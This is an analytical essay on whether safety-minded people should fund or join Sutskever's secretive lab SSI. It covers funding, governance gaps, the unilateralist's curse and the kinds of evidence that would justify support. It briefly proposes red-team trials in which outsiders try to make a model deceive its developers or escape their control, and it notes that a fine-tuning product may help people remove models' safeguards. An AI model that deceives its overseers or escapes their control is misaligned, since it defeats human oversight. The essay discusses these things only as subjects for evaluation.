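|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Early 2025 | About $2 billion, with Greenoaks Capital leading | $30–32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion from Nvidia | Not public |

CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* attributes the Nvidia figure to one person briefed on the deal. Estimates of the total also differ. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion.

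Gross left for Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy SSI, according to i-SCOOP's *safe superintelligence*. Sutskever took over as chief executive. The failed purchase is some evidence that SSI's leaders can turn down a lot of money, although Gross, one of its three founders, went to work for Meta.

The plan to release nothing before superintelligence has since weakened. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. In the same interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He thought more data and computing power would still help, but the next big advance would need new ideas.

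By July 2026 SSI had announced that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In early August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an SSI investor, wrote that he had just tried the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it, but many people guessed that it was SSI's. Singh's survey of new labs, published on 22 October, mentions a product from the rival startup Thinking Machines Lab but none from SSI.

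### What outsiders know about SSI

SSI published no research in its first two years. Sutskever has said that its work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. He also thinks today's models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. A method that fixed this might make AI safer, since a model could then apply human values in situations its developers hadn't foreseen, but it would also make AI much more capable.

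The secrecy extends to the company's staff of a little over 50. In 2025 the company discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn and required job candidates to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the office (JNS attributes these details to people familiar with the company).

SSI's founding statement contains nothing about who sits on its board, who could overrule Sutskever, or what result would make the company stop. It doesn't mention outside evaluators or explain how anyone would measure whether safety was "ahead" of capabilities.

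Nvidia (2026) said that it invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research. SSI can therefore show its work to an outsider it trusts without making it public. But Nvidia sells chips, so it had more reason to ask whether the method would work on a large computer than whether the result would be safe.

### Why a safety supporter might want SSI to exist

At OpenAI, products competed with safety research for staff and computing power. A lab with no users can put all its staff and computing power into research, and it doesn't have to match a rival's launch. If it finds a problem, it can spend another six months on it without losing subscribers. Sutskever has more reason than most founders to care about this, because he was at OpenAI when the competition between products and safety research became a problem.

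Secrecy also limits some of the ways SSI could speed up AI. SSI has published no methods for rivals to copy. It couldn't cause public excitement on the scale of ChatGPT without releasing something, though its funding and rumours about its model have attracted attention.

Supporters can add that the AI industry gains a careful developer. If several labs are close to superintelligence, it is better if one more of them is led by someone who fears it. That benefit depends on SSI reaching superintelligence at about the same time as the others. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if current trends continue. If they do arrive that soon, SSI may have little effect, because it is still building its first large computer. But SSI could matter a great deal if progress depends on an idea that the bigger labs have missed.

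### Why another safety supporter might not

When SSI announced its founding, one commenter saw a disturbing pattern in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company and founds a supposedly safer one, which market forces then turn into another competitor. Tallinn had a similar worry about Anthropic when he called it "proliferation".

A new lab's competition for engineers and chips is less clearly harmful than it seems. An engineer who joins SSI usually leaves another AI company, which then goes a little slower. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each chip SSI gets is one that another customer doesn't. The greater danger is that rivals hurry. Even a false rumour that a small lab has found a better method could make OpenAI or Google skip a test.

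A lab with no product also lacks several outside checks. Users can't find faults in a model they have never used, and evaluators who test models before release have nothing to test. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a lab without revenue appears to be exempt. But a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face.

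Investors will eventually want their money back. Suppose SSI has a one in ten chance of succeeding and is otherwise worthless. People who bought shares at a valuation of $32 billion then need a successful SSI to be worth $320 billion to break even on average, ignoring dilution from later rounds. The company can't be worth that much if it builds superintelligence and decides it is too dangerous to release. The "straight shot" therefore postpones commercial pressure until SSI has built superintelligence, when that pressure could do the most harm.

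Some of SSI's investors also don't share its founders' fears. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that hasn't invested in SSI, told The Wall Street Journal that the attraction was a very risky bet that might let an investor share in changing the world. That motive is normal for a venture capitalist, but it wouldn't lead one to support a long delay.

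### Three labs at the time of their founding

OpenAI and Anthropic also began with promises about safety or the public good. The terms on which they started were quite different from SSI's.

| | OpenAI, 2015 | Anthropic, 2021 | SSI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | AI that benefits humanity, free from the need for financial returns | Research on steerable, interpretable and robust models, with deployment later | Superintelligence as the only product, with safety always ahead |
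| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Company with shareholders |
| Oversight | Its own board | Its own board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust came later | None announced beyond the company's own leaders |
| Investors' rights | No investors; donors received no shares | Shares, some of them without votes in the second round | Shares; voting and exit terms not public |
| What outsiders could verify | Papers, code and a nonprofit's tax filings | Published papers and the main investors | Founders, main investors and approximate sums |

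OpenAI had the strongest legal protection against investors and still created a for-profit company within four years. Anthropic has since narrowed its pledge to pause. These cases give little reason to think that a founding promise will last, and SSI faces fewer legal obstacles to breaking its promise than OpenAI did. But a nonprofit board and published papers didn't stop OpenAI from changing, so SSI's lack of them may have less effect on what the company does than on how soon anyone notices a change.

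A private company can keep its internal arrangements hidden for years. According to Zvi's *AI #192*, people learned the exact structure of corporate control at Anthropic from the prospectus for its share sale, more than five years after the company was founded. SSI has no such sale planned.

### The unilateralist's curse

Safety-minded people disagreed about whether founding OpenAI, Anthropic or SSI was a good idea, but the founders didn't need the agreement of those who thought it was a bad one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning groups can each take the same action alone, the most optimistic group determines whether it happens. The action then happens too often, even if every group is honest and unbiased.

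Suppose five groups are each thinking of founding a lab, and the true value of doing so is −1. Each group estimates this value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 2. A group will wrongly conclude that the lab is worth founding if its error is greater than +1, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31 percent of the time. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 percent, so the chance that at least one group founds a lab is about 84 percent. With ten groups it would be about 98 percent.

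Unlike the optimizer's curse, which misleads a single funder choosing among several grants, this problem arises when several groups judge the same project.

The five groups could do better with a different rule. The table also includes a useful lab, worth +1, because a rule that stops every lab would stop useful ones too.

| Rule | Chance that a lab worth −1 starts | Chance that a lab worth +1 starts |
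|---|---|---|
| Each group acts on its own estimate | 84% | Over 99% |
| Each group acts only if its estimate is above 1.9 | 31% | 85% |
| A majority must be in favour | 17% | 83% |
| The groups act on their average estimate | 13% | 87% |
| Any group can veto | Under 1% | 16% |

The threshold of 1.9 brings the chance of founding a harmful lab back to what it would be if only one group were considering it. A group can adopt this rule without talking to anyone, as long as it knows roughly how many others are in the same position. Averaging the groups' estimates works better in this example because the errors partly cancel. Giving every group a veto makes the opposite mistake, since the most pessimistic group then decides.

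Real founders' errors are correlated. The people who started Anthropic and SSI had worked together at OpenAI and heard many of the same arguments. If all five groups in the example made the same error, the chance of a harmful lab would fall from 84 percent to 31 percent, but a vote or an average would no longer reduce it.

A founder may also know something that the others don't. If Sutskever has found a safer way to build AI, the opinions of four groups that have never seen it shouldn't count as much as his. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend sharing evidence where possible, and deferring to others in some cases where it isn't. SSI's secrecy makes sharing evidence hard, but Sutskever could still show his plan in confidence to a few people who are likely to oppose it, much as he showed his research to Nvidia. If they changed their minds, that would be much better evidence than the enthusiasm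 of people who had chosen to invest.

The curse also affects funding. After nine careful investors have refused a founder, the founder can go to a tenth, who may not know about the refusals. An investor considering a new lab should therefore ask who has already turned it down and why.

### Other labs that make a safety claim

SSI belongs to a wave of research companies that the press calls neolabs. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and just over half had published code. Most don't present themselves mainly as safety projects, so supporters have to look at each one's plan.

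Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It wants AI to extend people's will and judgment, which is partly a safety aim because it keeps people in charge. Unlike SSI, it started selling a product early. The product, Tinker, lets outside researchers and developers adapt models to their own purposes, but it may also help people remove the models' safeguards.

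LawZero is closer to what safety donors usually support. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it as a nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors who included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. It aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and to use it as a check on AI agents. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, another nonprofit, is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Like Resolution, these nonprofits have no shareholders expecting a product. They could still publish a method that makes AI more capable, and LawZero would need much more money if its approach required models as large as those it was meant to check.

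According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), SSI's named investors are mostly venture capital firms and large technology companies, including Alphabet, whose chips SSI used before the Nvidia deal. A safety-minded investor with $10 million would add about 0.1 percent to the $8 billion SSI has raised and could expect little influence in return. Other investors would almost certainly have supplied the money anyway. The same sum would have increased LawZero's starting budget by a third.

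Joining SSI is a bigger decision than investing in it. A researcher on a staff of 50 may talk to Sutskever every week, whereas a new employee at OpenAI is one of thousands. The SSI recruit therefore has a better chance of influencing the company, but a talented one could also speed up the project considerably. If the research fails or the company changes course, the recruit's silence about it may also be harder to reverse than an investment.

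### Evidence that would justify support

A promise to be safe is weak evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless lab can make it just as easily. Suppose a donor thinks that 30 percent of new safety-branded labs are careful, and that supporting one is worth +1 if it is careful and −1 if it isn't. All of the careful labs promise to put safety first, but so do 90 percent of the others. Such a promise raises the donor's confidence that a lab is careful from 30 percent to only 32 percent, and support is worthwhile only above 50 percent.

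Now suppose the lab agrees to let an independent evaluator inspect its research. If 80 percent of careful labs would agree and only 20 percent of careless ones would, the donor's confidence that the lab is careful rises to 66 percent. If the lab refuses, that confidence falls to 11 percent. These percentages are invented, and agreement would be weaker evidence once labs knew that donors were looking for it. If half of careless labs agreed, the donor's confidence would rise to only 43 percent, and the donor would then need to know what the evaluator found.

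For SSI, the inspection could begin with the claim that safety stays ahead of capabilities. SSI would have to say what it measures, and an evaluator could check whether that measure would have given a warning before known failures in other labs' models. SSI could keep its training method secret while letting the evaluator publish the result. It could also have outsiders try to make one of its smaller models deceive its developers or escape their control, and run the same trial on an ordinary model of similar ability. If SSI's model behaved better in situations its developers hadn't prepared for, this would support the claim that the new approach improves safety and not just capabilities.

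The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping labs inspect each other, according to Zvi's *AI #189*. A method that let two competitors check each other without revealing trade secrets would suit SSI particularly well, since it has more to keep secret than most labs and fewer commercial reasons to let outsiders inspect it.

A supporter should also see SSI's terms with its investors, to learn whether they can replace Sutskever, force a sale or demand a release, and whether anyone outside the company must consent before it changes its purpose. The supporter should ask what SSI would do if its method worked but its safety test results were unclear, as Anthropic's were for biological knowledge. A written answer from before the large training run would be more useful than one given afterwards, when SSI would have a working model and investors who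 had waited years for it.

The researchers SSI wants to hire are probably best placed to ask. Nvidia got to see the research because SSI wanted its money and chips. A sought-after researcher could ask to see the investor terms and stopping conditions before accepting a job, and ask for the right to tell an outside evaluator if the company ignored them.
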